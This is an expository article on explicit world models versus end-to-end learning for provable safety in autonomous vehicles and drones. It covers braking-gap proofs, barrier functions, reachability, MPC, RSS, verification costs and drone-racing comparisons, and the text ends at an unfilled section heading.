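# Explicit World Models versus End-to-End Learning for Verifiable Safety

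## What is the difference between an explicit world model and end-to-end learning?

Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and warehouse robots all need a rule for turning sensor readings into actions. Engineers can produce this rule in two broad ways. They can build a world model, which describes how the machine's surroundings change and how its actions affect them, and then choose actions based on what the model predicts for each. Or they can use end-to-end learning, which trains a neural network, on recorded examples or by trial and error, to map sensor readings directly to suitable actions without a separate description of the surroundings. The choice matters for safety as well as performance, because a proof that a machine will do no harm has to refer to some description of the surroundings in which harm could occur.

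Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) distinguishes an explicit world model, which is a model of the surroundings that a user can query separately, from an implicit one, which is predictive structure inside a network that cannot be queried in this way. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) instead reserves "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand and calls learned models implicit. Oh's usage suits questions of safety better, because engineers can test a separate model against measurements whether or not a person wrote it.

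### State, action, dynamics and policy

The basic terms come from control engineering, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give them in their standard form. The state is the set of quantities that matter for what happens next. An action is whatever the system can choose to do. An observation is what the sensors deliver, usually an incomplete and noisy view of the state. The dynamics are the rule by which one state leads to another:

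next state = f(state, action) + disturbance

The disturbance stands for everything that f leaves out, such as a gust of wind. Schoellig and colleagues put it inside f, so it can act in more complicated ways than simple addition. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy and its surroundings form a closed loop, since each action changes the state and therefore the next observation.

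Take a car that approaches a stopped obstacle. The car travels at speed v and the gap to the obstacle is d. A reaction delay τ passes between the first observation that calls for braking and the moment the brakes bite, after which the car slows with deceleration a. Suppose v is 20 metres per second, d is 50 metres, τ is half a second and a is 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Over a short time step Δt the dynamics are roughly:

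next gap = d − v·Δt

next speed = v − b·Δt + disturbance

Here b is the car's actual braking, which is zero until the delay ends and then equals a until the car stops. The state therefore has to include the remaining delay as well as d and v. A camera provides an image, not measurements of these quantities, so some part of the system has to turn that image into a braking decision.

### Three families of system

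In model-based control, engineers write the model, usually from physics, and the system uses it to calculate which actions to take. For the braking car, they would write the two equations above, measure τ and a on a test track, and have the car estimate d and v from radar or camera readings. In a common method called model predictive control, the controller computes the consequences of many possible sequences of braking commands at every step. It picks the best sequence that keeps the gap above zero, carries out the first command, and then repeats the calculation. Model-based control can still involve learning, since engineers often fit numbers such as a to data, which is called system identification.

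Model-based reinforcement learning replaces the written equations with a model learned from data. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, and a model lets some of those trials run on predictions instead of in the real world. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics: a program can return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time. A car on a real road gets only one attempt at braking 50 metres from an obstacle. With a learned model, engineers record many approaches to obstacles, train a network to predict what follows each braking command, and train the policy on those predictions.

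The finished system can use its learned model in two ways. In decision-time planning, it uses the model to search through possible futures before each action. In background planning, the model is used only to train a policy, which then acts without it. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), decision-time planning lets engineers switch to a new reward without retraining the model, but it is much slower. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the game-playing program MuZero as an example of decision-time planning. Dreamer, a family of methods that Oh explains at length, uses background planning and trains its policy on sequences of events generated by the model.

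An end-to-end policy uses one network to turn raw observations into actions. For the braking car, engineers might train the network to reproduce human drivers' pedal movements from camera video. They could also use model-free reinforcement learning. When the obstacle comes into view, the network outputs a braking command, but no number inside it has to correspond to d, τ or a. If the car brakes too late, engineers have no equation to correct and must change the training data, the reward or the network.

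Such a network may still contain something like a model, spread through its weights, though how much of one is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports an experiment in which researchers from Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions between points in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have made the detours easy. The experiment shows that good performance is weak evidence of a coherent model, although one experiment on one kind of network can't rule out that end-to-end training sometimes produces one.

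### Where real systems fall

The families overlap. Moerland and colleagues count AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, as model-based reinforcement learning because it learns a policy, even though people supplied its model, the rules of the game. We can classify a system more precisely than these families do by asking who wrote the model, whether a human can read it, and whether the system uses it when it acts.

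| System | Who wrote the model? | Can a human read it? | Does the system consult it when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking controller that calculates on written equations | Engineers | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | People (the rules of the game) | Yes | Yes, alongside a learned network |
| Driving policy trained in a hand-coded simulator | Engineers | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Learned from data | No | Yes |
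| Dreamer | Learned from data | No | No |
| Network that imitates human drivers | No separate model | – | – |

Comma's driver-assistance system, openpilot, has moved across much of this table toward end-to-end learning. In older versions, a network predicted the path a human driver would take, and a model predictive controller worked out how to make the car follow it. The controller needed careful tuning by hand. According to comma's release notes, *openpilot 0.10* (2025) removed the controller for steering, and for speed in Experimental mode, and used a learned world model to supervise training instead. The default mode kept a conventional rule for following the car ahead.

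With *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma also began using a learned model to generate the training video. The model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving. Given recent camera frames and a steering or acceleration command, it predicts the next frame, and a small network learns to drive inside those predictions. In the car, the small network runs without the simulator. The switch was made partly because the earlier, hand-coded simulator could render only small departures from the recorded speed, so training included few examples of braking or accelerating to a suitable speed. Training in it also tended to produce policies that exploited flaws in the simulated images, which shows that a model people can read can still be inaccurate.

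The opposite combination, a separate model that nobody can read, is now common. Waymo (2026) uses a learned simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, to prepare its driverless cars for events as rare as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo's engineers can query the simulator, for instance by replaying a recorded drive to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. But the simulator contains no list of equations for them to check.

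A typical learned model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how that list changes. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model physically interpretable if some translation turns z into physical quantities and agrees with physics over time. Predicting one step ahead and then translating must give the same answer as translating first and then applying the true dynamics. For the braking car, the translation would have to recover d and v from z, and the predicted z would have to translate into the car's actual gap and speed one step later. Learned models mostly fail this condition because training tends to spread each physical quantity over many of the numbers in z. Peper and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot get physical guarantees by analyzing which states such a model can reach.

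### From hand-built models to learned ones

The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a table using a description of a miniature block world, and *Business World Model* (2026) places Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 planning research in the same tradition. The approach scaled badly. Shakey, a mobile robot of that period, worked very slowly and needed a new symbolic description whenever it moved or its surroundings changed. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had turned against explicit representations, arguing that "the world is its own best model", and built robots that reacted directly to their sensors. *Intelligence without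 Representation*, a historical study with the same main title as Brooks's own paper, quotes a later clarification in which he allowed "partial models of the world" but still rejected traditional schemes of representation and any explicit representation of goals inside the machine.

Researchers later returned to world models, this time learning them from data. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber trained recurrent neural networks to predict an environment, and at about the same time Richard Sutton's Dyna system combined real experience, a learned model and planning in one loop. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber split an agent into a network that compresses images, another that predicts what comes next, and a simple controller that can train on the predictions. Companies now build world models too. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who regards large language models as a dead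 end, left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI.

### Three tests for comparing them

Explicit world models and end-to-end learning differ mainly in what can be guaranteed, what an auditor can inspect and which failures engineers can foresee. A guarantee needs a specification, which states precisely what behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. For the braking car, it could be that the gap d stays above zero until the car stops. Under a list of stated assumptions, a guarantee is then either a proof that the specification holds or a bound on the probability that it does.

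A proof's guarantee is always conditional, because the proof applies to a mathematical description rather than the actual road. If τ is half a second and a is 8, the equations imply that the car stops short of the obstacle. But no proof can establish that the brakes will deliver 8 on a given morning. If they deliver only 4 on a wet road, the car hits the obstacle, which doesn't contradict the theorem because one of its conditions wasn't met.

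Safety claims made without a world model still depend on assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes proving AI systems safe relative to world models, points out that without such a model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. One might prove that the network commands full braking for every image in some set, but proving that the car then avoids the obstacle also requires a model of how the car moves when it brakes. Test driving relies on assumptions too, since a million safe miles are weak evidence about the next million if other drivers start to behave differently around driverless cars. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. That seems right, although making an assumption explicit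 does not make it more likely to be true.

They also show how to adjust confidence in a proof for possible errors in its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For example, if ε is 0.001 and there are ten steps a second, this bound is about 97% over the three seconds the car takes to stop, but only about 37% over a hundred seconds of driving.

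Auditability is how far an outsider can inspect a system's assumptions and trace a decision to its causes. An auditor of the written braking model can trace the figure of 8 to the brake tests behind it. Accurate predictions alone don't make this possible. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty and safety constraints are often kept outside today's learned models, even though safety claims depend on them.

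Failure predictability is how well engineers can name in advance the conditions under which a system will fail. They can see from the braking equations that a slippery road or a slower brake will cause trouble. Failures are harder to predict in Zou's example, where a learned model may have picked up a correlation between poor visibility and collisions, but the engineer needs to know how worsening visibility would affect this car's safety.

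A system can do well on provability and badly on interpretability, or the reverse. Engineers may be able to prove a property of a network even though no outsider can explain its individual decisions. A crude written model may support no useful proof about icy roads but still make it clear to readers that ice is where the car will fail.

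## What can be guaranteed when engineers write the model?

With a written model, engineers can prove statements about every future that the model allows, including futures that no test covered. The braking car gives the simplest case. It travels at speed v for τ seconds before the brakes bite, which uses up vτ metres. It then slows at a constant rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) metres. The car stops short of the obstacle as long as the gap, when the need to brake first arises, is larger than the sum:

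safe gap = vτ + v²/(2a)

With the earlier figures, a speed of 20 metres per second, a delay of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the delay adds 10 metres and the braking adds 25, so the safe gap is 35 metres.

Roboticists have proved the same kind of result by computer. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that a robot following their rules never hits a stationary obstacle. The robot may brake at any time but may accelerate only if the gap exceeds a safe value. Up to τ seconds can pass before the robot's next decision, so the safe value must include the extra distance it would travel by accelerating during that delay and the extra distance it would then need to brake. If the car in the example could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during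 the delay, its safe gap would rise from 35 to about 38 metres. With no acceleration, their condition reduces to the formula above. The prover works with symbols instead of numbers, so a single theorem covers every speed and braking strength. The theorem also covers curved paths.

Few machines have equations this easy to solve. For the rest, control engineers have more general methods, which mostly avoid solving the equations.

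### Lyapunov functions: proving that a system settles

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system has to approach the target, much as a ball with friction comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Schoellig and colleagues state the condition as:

V(next state) − V(state) ≤ −α(distance from the target)

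Here α is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. Engineers check this inequality for all states near the target without having to calculate a full trajectory.

Suppose a car's cruise control should hold 20 metres per second on an open road. Let e be the error in speed, and suppose the controller removes 5% of e every tenth of a second. With V = e², each step reduces V to about 90% of its previous value, which proves that the speed converges to the target. On a slope of about 2%, gravity adds at most 0.02 metres per second of new error at each step. The error may then never reach zero, but it shrinks toward a band of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 metres per second around the target. Engineers call this weaker property input-to-state stability, which means that the size of the disturbance limits the error that remains.

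A stable controller can still be unsafe. It could drive the car through the obstacle and bring it smoothly to rest ten metres beyond, with V falling all the way. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) borrows a distinction from computer science between liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, and safety properties, which require that something bad never does. Engineers can sometimes get safety from a Lyapunov function by finding a level of V below which every state is safe. But the Lyapunov condition also forbids any move from a lower to a higher value of V inside that region, and many of those moves are harmless.

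### Barrier functions: proving that a system never leaves a safe set

A barrier function h drops this extra restriction. It is non-negative on a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. Engineers have to show that in every safe state the system has at least one available action for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is again zero at zero and increasing. So h may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. To leave the safe set, h would have to pass through zero while falling, and the condition rules that out. The mathematician Nagumo proved the underlying theorem about the boundary in the 1940s. When time runs in steps, the argument is only arithmetic: if h may lose at most a tenth of its value per step, the next value is at least 0.9h, which cannot be negative if h was not.

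The condition shows that a safe action exists. As *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) points out, showing that a particular controller keeps the system in the set also requires showing that the controller always chooses such an action.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding h. The obvious candidate for the car is the gap d, and it fails. If the gap has shrunk to zero while the car is still doing 20 metres per second, no braking can stop it from shrinking further at that moment. Ames and colleagues describe a way around this. Engineers pick an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest gap that the manoeuvre would leave. If we ignore the delay, that gives:

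h = d − v²/(2a)

When the car brakes at a rate b, the gap shrinks at speed v while the stopping distance shrinks at vb/a, so h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a). Full braking makes this rate zero, so the car can always satisfy the condition. If α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the condition becomes b ≥ a(1 − h/v). At 20 metres per second, the car may coast until the gap is 45 metres. It has to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more when the gap is 35 metres, and at the full 8 when the gap is 25 metres.

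In principle, requiring a barrier function does not shrink the safe set. Ames and colleagues state a theorem that if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then a smooth function describing that set satisfies the barrier condition, given a mild requirement on its slope at the boundary. In practice, engineers often have a computer search for the function among polynomials, and the search may return a smaller safe set than the system could have. They also note that a barrier function that satisfies its condition outside the safe set will pull the system back if noise pushes it out. This doesn't help the braking car, because once h is negative, full braking only holds it constant and the car will hit the obstacle.

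Engineers can also use the barrier inequality to correct the actions of a learned policy.

### Reachability analysis: finding where it is already too late

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set instead of guessing it. It starts from the failure states, in which the car touches the obstacle while moving, and works backward. A computer finds the states from which every available action leads to failure within one short step, then the states from which every action leads to those, and so on. The result is the backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it with disturbances included:

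tube = all states from which, whatever the control does, some disturbance brings the system into a failure state within time T

The disturbance here is the worst possible for the given control. The tube includes states that lead to failure at any point within time T. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) contrasts it with the set of states that lead to failure at exactly time T, which could leave out a car that hits something earlier.

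For a car that cannot steer around the obstacle, the tube is every combination of speed v and gap d with d ≤ vτ + v²/(2a). Its edge is at a gap of about 11 metres at 10 metres per second, 35 metres at 20, and 71 metres at 30. From 20 metres per second the car stops within 3 seconds, so the calculation for that speed need not cover a longer period.

Most systems have no such formula. For these, a computer lays a grid over all the states and stores at each point the best safety margin that the control can secure against the worst disturbance. It finds these values by solving a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of state variables. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that when the time limit is infinite, the states outside the tube form the largest set in which any control can keep the modeled system safe,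 so a guessed barrier function can at best give the same set.

### Model predictive control: making sure that a safe plan always exists

A model predictive controller looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so its plan can be safe up to the last step and still leave the system unable to stay safe afterwards. Suppose the car plans only one second ahead and is 21 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Coasting for that second leaves a gap of 1 metre, so the plan passes the check, but the car needs 25 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately.

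The standard remedy is a terminal safe set S. Every state in S has to satisfy the constraints, and a known action has to keep the system in S from then on. For the car, S can be "stopped in front of the obstacle", with the brakes held on as the known action. At each step, the controller looks for the cheapest sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u₍N−1₎ such that:

each next state = f(state, action), every state on the way is safe, and the last state x₍N₎ is in S

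Suppose the controller has such a plan now. It carries out u₀, and if the model is exact, the car reaches the state the plan predicted. The remaining actions lead safely from there to x₍N₎, and the known action extends the plan by one more step inside S. So a safe plan exists at the next step and, by the same argument, at every step after that. The controller may find a better plan, but this one is always available. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives this argument and calls the property recursive feasibility.

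Choosing S involves a compromise between simplicity and plan length. "Stopped" is easy to check, but a car at 20 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so a controller that plans one second ahead would find no acceptable plan. A larger set, such as all states with d > v²/(2a), permits shorter plans, but engineers struggle to find such sets for complicated machines. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes them as extremely hard, if not impossible, to compute for nonlinear systems, and notes that using resting states instead can drastically reduce the number of situations from which the controller works.

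### A valid proof on a wet road

All of these calculations for the obstacle used a = 8. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4, the braking distance doubles to 50 metres and the safe gap becomes 60. If engineers programmed the car with the dry-road figure, it responds at 35 metres, loses 10 metres to the delay and has 25 metres left in which to brake. Its speed at the obstacle is then:

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200 ≈ 14 metres per second

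That is about 50 kilometres per hour, so the car has lost less than a third of its speed, although every step of the proof was valid.

The more general methods fail at the same point. Under full braking, the dry-road h now falls at half the car's speed instead of staying constant. In model predictive control, the car is going faster after one step than the plan predicted, so the rest of the old plan may no longer end in S.

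Even a deceleration of 4 m/s² may be too high an assumption for a wet road. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* states that stopping distances in wet weather will be at least double those on dry roads. For this car, that is 70 metres or more, which implies a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s² at most.

### Proving safety for every value inside a bound

Engineers can protect a proof against this kind of error by replacing a number with a range. They assume only that a is at least 4, rather than exactly 8, and prove that the car is safe for every such value. The model becomes an over-approximation, which means it includes everything the real car can do and probably some things it can't, so a proof that covers every behavior in the model also covers the real car.

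Schoellig and colleagues describe how each method accounts for uncertainty. Reachability analysis treats the disturbance as an adversary, robust barrier functions include the uncertainty in their inequality, and predictive controllers tighten their constraints to leave room for error. In *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018), for instance, the terminal set contains only states from which the car stays within its limits for every disturbance and steering error inside the assumed bounds.

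Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of their theorem for errors in measured position, errors in measured speed, and brakes that deliver less than the controller commands. To adjust the formula for the safe gap, engineers add the largest position error, use the highest speed consistent with the measurement, and assume the weakest braking the brakes could deliver. If the example car measures its gap to within 1 metre and its speed to within 0.5 metres per second, and its brakes deliver at least 4 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 20.5 × 0.5 + 20.5²/8 + 1, or about 64 metres.

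The car has to keep this gap on dry days too. If it can see only 35 metres ahead, it has to slow from 20 to about 15 metres per second in any weather, even with perfect measurements. Simplifications in the proof can add to the caution. Mitsch and colleagues replaced the circle around their robot with a square to make the arithmetic easier, so the robot may have to stay up to 41% further than necessary from an obstacle on the diagonal.

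The costs become much larger once other vehicles are involved. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, for the driverless-car company Mobileye. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe gap is:

vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f)

(or zero, if this comes out negative). Here A is the most that the following car might accelerate during its delay, a is the least braking it will then apply, v_f is the leader's speed and a_f is the hardest the leader might brake. If the leader is standing still and A is zero, this is the formula from the start of the section. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction over successive stretches of time that a car which always responds correctly when the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the one in front,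 as long as the leader brakes no harder than a_f and doesn't reverse. If engineers raise a_f, the assumption about the leader's braking fails less often, but the car drives more cautiously. If they let a_f go to infinity, the car has to keep as far from a moving car as from a parked one. The researchers conclude that regulators should settle on reasonable values.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the worst-case safe gap between two cars that both travel at 25 metres per second. If each can brake at 1 g or more (about 10 metres per second squared), the gap is about 49 metres. If the follower might be on ice, with braking as weak as 0.05 g, while the leader has good grip, the gap is 727 metres, which would be unacceptably long for driving in summer.

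Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry highway or icy slope, and proving safety separately within each. The car can then follow more closely on a dry road. However, the guarantee depends on whether the car has identified its region correctly, which they treat as a matter of probability. This seems a sensible trade, since uncertainty about whether the road is wet is easier to study than uncertainty about everything at once. The car could still crash on a wet road if it mistakes it for a dry one.

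Estimating the grip is also difficult. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car in which a data-driven component estimates the friction under the vehicle ahead. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because it understates how hard that vehicle can brake, which makes the calculated gap too short. For the car's own tyres, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too high. Engineers therefore need both a lower and an upper bound on friction, because no single value is cautious in both cases.

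Measurements can also narrow the bounds while the car drives. The lane-keeping controller does this by discarding values of the steering error that its observations have ruled out. Because the range only shrinks, a plan that was safe for the old range stays safe for the new one. But discarding values this way would be dangerous for a quantity that changes during the drive, such as grip on a road that turns from dry to icy.

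A car that never moves satisfies all of these safety conditions. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness results, for example that their robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. For the intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle stays above some minimum speed, since otherwise it could stop in the middle and block the way forever.

### What the proofs usually leave out

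The equations take d and v as given, although a real car only estimates them. Mitsch and colleagues allow for estimation errors up to some limit, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) does the same for barrier functions, but someone still has to establish that limit. Koopman and colleagues point out that sensor noise always leaves some chance of a run of bad readings. And if the camera misses the obstacle, the error in d has no useful limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their theorem about the driving rules only for a car that perceives the road correctly, and they handle sensing errors with a separate statistical argument. They aim for one fatal error in a billion hours by combining independent sensing systems, each of which engineers can test on recorded data.

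Software and hardware faults are usually outside the proof as well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study whether a car makes safe decisions, explicitly assuming that its components work without error. Further proofs can rule out some software faults, but not physical failures such as a burst brake line. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, cite a project that dealt with the algorithm behind their own robot model, using another theorem prover, Isabelle, to verify that a C program implements this obstacle-avoidance algorithm correctly.

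Other people are the hardest part to model. A car surrounded by vehicles on a busy highway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying parked. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision, provided that others behave within stated limits. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this as an assume-guarantee relationship. Koopman and colleagues list ways in which traffic can break the assumptions, such as when a car cuts in too close, or when the car ahead swerves away to reveal a much slower vehicle, hits a boulder and stops faster than its brakes could stop it, or slides backward down an icy hill.

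Koopman and colleagues also found a problem in the RSS proof. The proof assumes that the following car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's hardest braking, although the stated result does not mention this. It therefore compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a lorry travelling at 15. The lorry brakes as hard as it can, at 3 metres per second squared. The car continues at constant speed for half a second, then brakes at 9 metres per second squared. The formula gives a safe gap of 27.5 metres, which puts the car's stopping point just behind the lorry's. But after about three seconds, while both are still moving, the car has gained more than 30 metres on the lorry and has already hit it. Koopman and colleagues noticed such cases when they modelled the manoeuvre over time, and they published a corrected formula.

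## What does an explicit model cost to build, and how much performance does it give up?

The braking proofs need only a few numbers, which engineers can measure on a test track. Most machines need many more. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose simulator has 30 physical parameters, for things such as thrust, drag and motor response. The team also had to keep measuring, because the drone's camera sat on a flexible mount and a crash or repair could change where it pointed. After such a change, they flew the course with one of their safer controllers, and a computer then searched for the camera angles that best lined up the gates in the recorded images with the known gates on the track.

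*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) notes that predictive controllers need an accurate model of the drone, which is difficult to obtain, especially for the aerodynamics of complex manoeuvres.

The effort of building an explicit model can make safety guarantees possible. Schoellig and colleagues compare how much prior knowledge each family of methods requires with what it can guarantee. If engineers know the general form of the dynamics and fit only the coefficients to data, they can prove that the system stays stable and within its limits despite bounded errors. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little more than a reward and a definition of the states and actions, but it provides no guarantee of its own.

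### Computing power

Even a perfectly accurate model can be too large to analyze. Suppose the grid for a reachability analysis has 100 points along each variable. A grid over the braking car's gap and speed has 10,000 points, and adding the remaining reaction delay raises that to a million. Six variables give 10¹² points, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and the computer has to update them repeatedly.

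A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate take three numbers each, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10²⁴ points in total. Using ten points per variable reduces this to 10¹², but a grid that coarse would record a 50-metre gap only to within about 5 metres. Engineers can instead analyze parts of the system separately, but they then have to account for how the parts affect each other.

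A predictive controller considers only futures that start from the current state, so it doesn't need the grid. But it has to finish each calculation before the next action is due, on a computer the machine can carry.

### Proofs and their upkeep

The best-known figures for the work of proving software correct come from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers published a proof of its correctness in 2009. A kernel is the core program that controls what other programs can do with a computer's memory and processor. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the complete proof development has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of the kernel. CompCert, a verified compiler, has about five lines of proof for each line of compiler code.

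*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took about 12 person-years and cost $350 per line of code, which comes to roughly $3 million. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, gives a total of about 25 person-years, including kernel design and coding, research, and new tools. The proof the group describes does not cover about 1,200 lines of C start-up code or any of the 600 lines of assembly code.

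Developers have to verify the software again when they change it. When the seL4 team added one feature, called reply capabilities, they needed around a person-year to verify the kernel again. For a car company that updates its software every few weeks, this repeated work could matter more than the effort of the first proof.

A study of seL4 and other large proofs suggests that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work. Splitting it into ten independent parts would reduce that to ten times the work. Both *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* and *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* cite the study, and *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* recommends small modules with simple interfaces for this reason. Dividing a specification this way is easier for an operating system than for a car in traffic, where each vehicle's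 behaviour depends on the others.

### The price of caution in drone racing

An explicit model can also reduce performance, because engineers leave a margin for the model's errors. In drone racing, the loss can be measured directly in lap times. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compared two model-based controllers with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. One controller followed a trajectory that a computer had spent hours optimizing before the flight. The other, called contouring control, started from a rough path through the gates and calculated during the flight how fast the drone could move along it. The learned policy was a small neural network that turned the drone's state into commands.

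All three methods used the same simple equations for the drone. Song and colleagues tested each method in simulation from 50 starting positions, first with those equations and then with a more realistic model of the aerodynamics. They also flew a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Following a planned trajectory | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
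|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equations | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planned trajectory was fastest when the drone roughly matched the equations, but it used all the available thrust, so the controller had none left to correct a deviation. Most flights failed even in the tests with the simple equations, because those tests included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag.

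Engineers can make the model-based controllers more reliable by flying the drone more slowly. When earlier researchers capped the thrust below what the motors could deliver, the drone followed its trajectory successfully every time but took 6.12 seconds per lap. Contouring control required an expert to tune the controller at the track, and reliable flight took 5.8 seconds per lap. These lap times were about 14% and 8% longer than the learned policy's 5.35 seconds. But the learned policy still failed in 15% of its real flights, so a delivery company might reasonably prefer a slower, more reliable drone.

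Song and colleagues then investigated why learning had won. One possibility was that reinforcement learning is simply better at optimizing. To test this, they trained a policy on the same objective as the predictive controller, which was to stay close to the planned trajectory. The predictive controller did this more accurately, and both failed in the realistic simulation. Next, they used reinforcement learning with two different objectives. The policy that had to follow the trajectory failed in the realistic simulation, while a policy that they rewarded for progress toward the next gate got through. At each step, its reward was:

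(previous distance to the gate) − (new distance to the gate) − 0.01 × (rotation rate)

The reward also included a penalty for crashing and a bonus for finishing. A drone trained with this reward can take the best route from wherever a gust pushes it, instead of trying to return to a plan that may no longer be feasible. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it "optimizes a better objective".

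The learned policy also relied on an explicit model, since it trained entirely in a simulator based on the simple equations. The simulator varied thrust and drag at random, so the policy learned to fly many slightly different drones. Reinforcement learning therefore spared the team from making the model accurate and tuning the controller at the track, but they still had to write the equations.

Later work suggests that model-based controllers can use the better objective too. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, gave one a similar gate-progress objective. Most predictive controllers need a smooth objective, but this objective jumps whenever the target switches to the next gate. Their controller therefore simulates thousands of random variations on its current plan, using the drone's equations, and averages them with the most weight on the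 best. On a small real track, it finished in 6.56 seconds, compared with a theoretical optimum of 6.33. A contouring controller was faster, at 5.84 seconds, but passed through the gates less accurately.

The drawback was the computation required. Each decision took 0.4 milliseconds on a desktop computer but 6.7 on the drone's onboard computer, and Zhao and colleagues had to cut the number of variations from 8,192 to 2,048. They did not race their controller against a learned policy, so it is unclear whether the controller would cope with errors in the model as well as a learned policy would.

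Other researchers dispute how large the advantage of learning is. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) states that improved contouring controllers fly more consistently than learned policies in repeated real-world trials, with comparable lap times. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches by putting a predictive controller inside a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The controller handles the next few moments, while learning handles longer-term goals.

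The strongest race result still belongs to a learned controller. Song and colleagues' policy had relied on an external motion-tracking system to beat three professional pilots. In April 2025, Bahnam and colleagues' drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi using only a single camera and onboard motion sensors. A network with three layers of 64 neurons sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. A separate component estimated the drone's position from the images and an explicit model of its motion, so the system wasn't fully end-to-end.

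Learned controllers also have to trade speed for reliability. Bahnam and colleagues' fastest network flew two laps in under 17 seconds. Their most reliable one had a best time of about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of its 43 flights. Development or hardware problems caused most of the failures.

### Modelling other drivers

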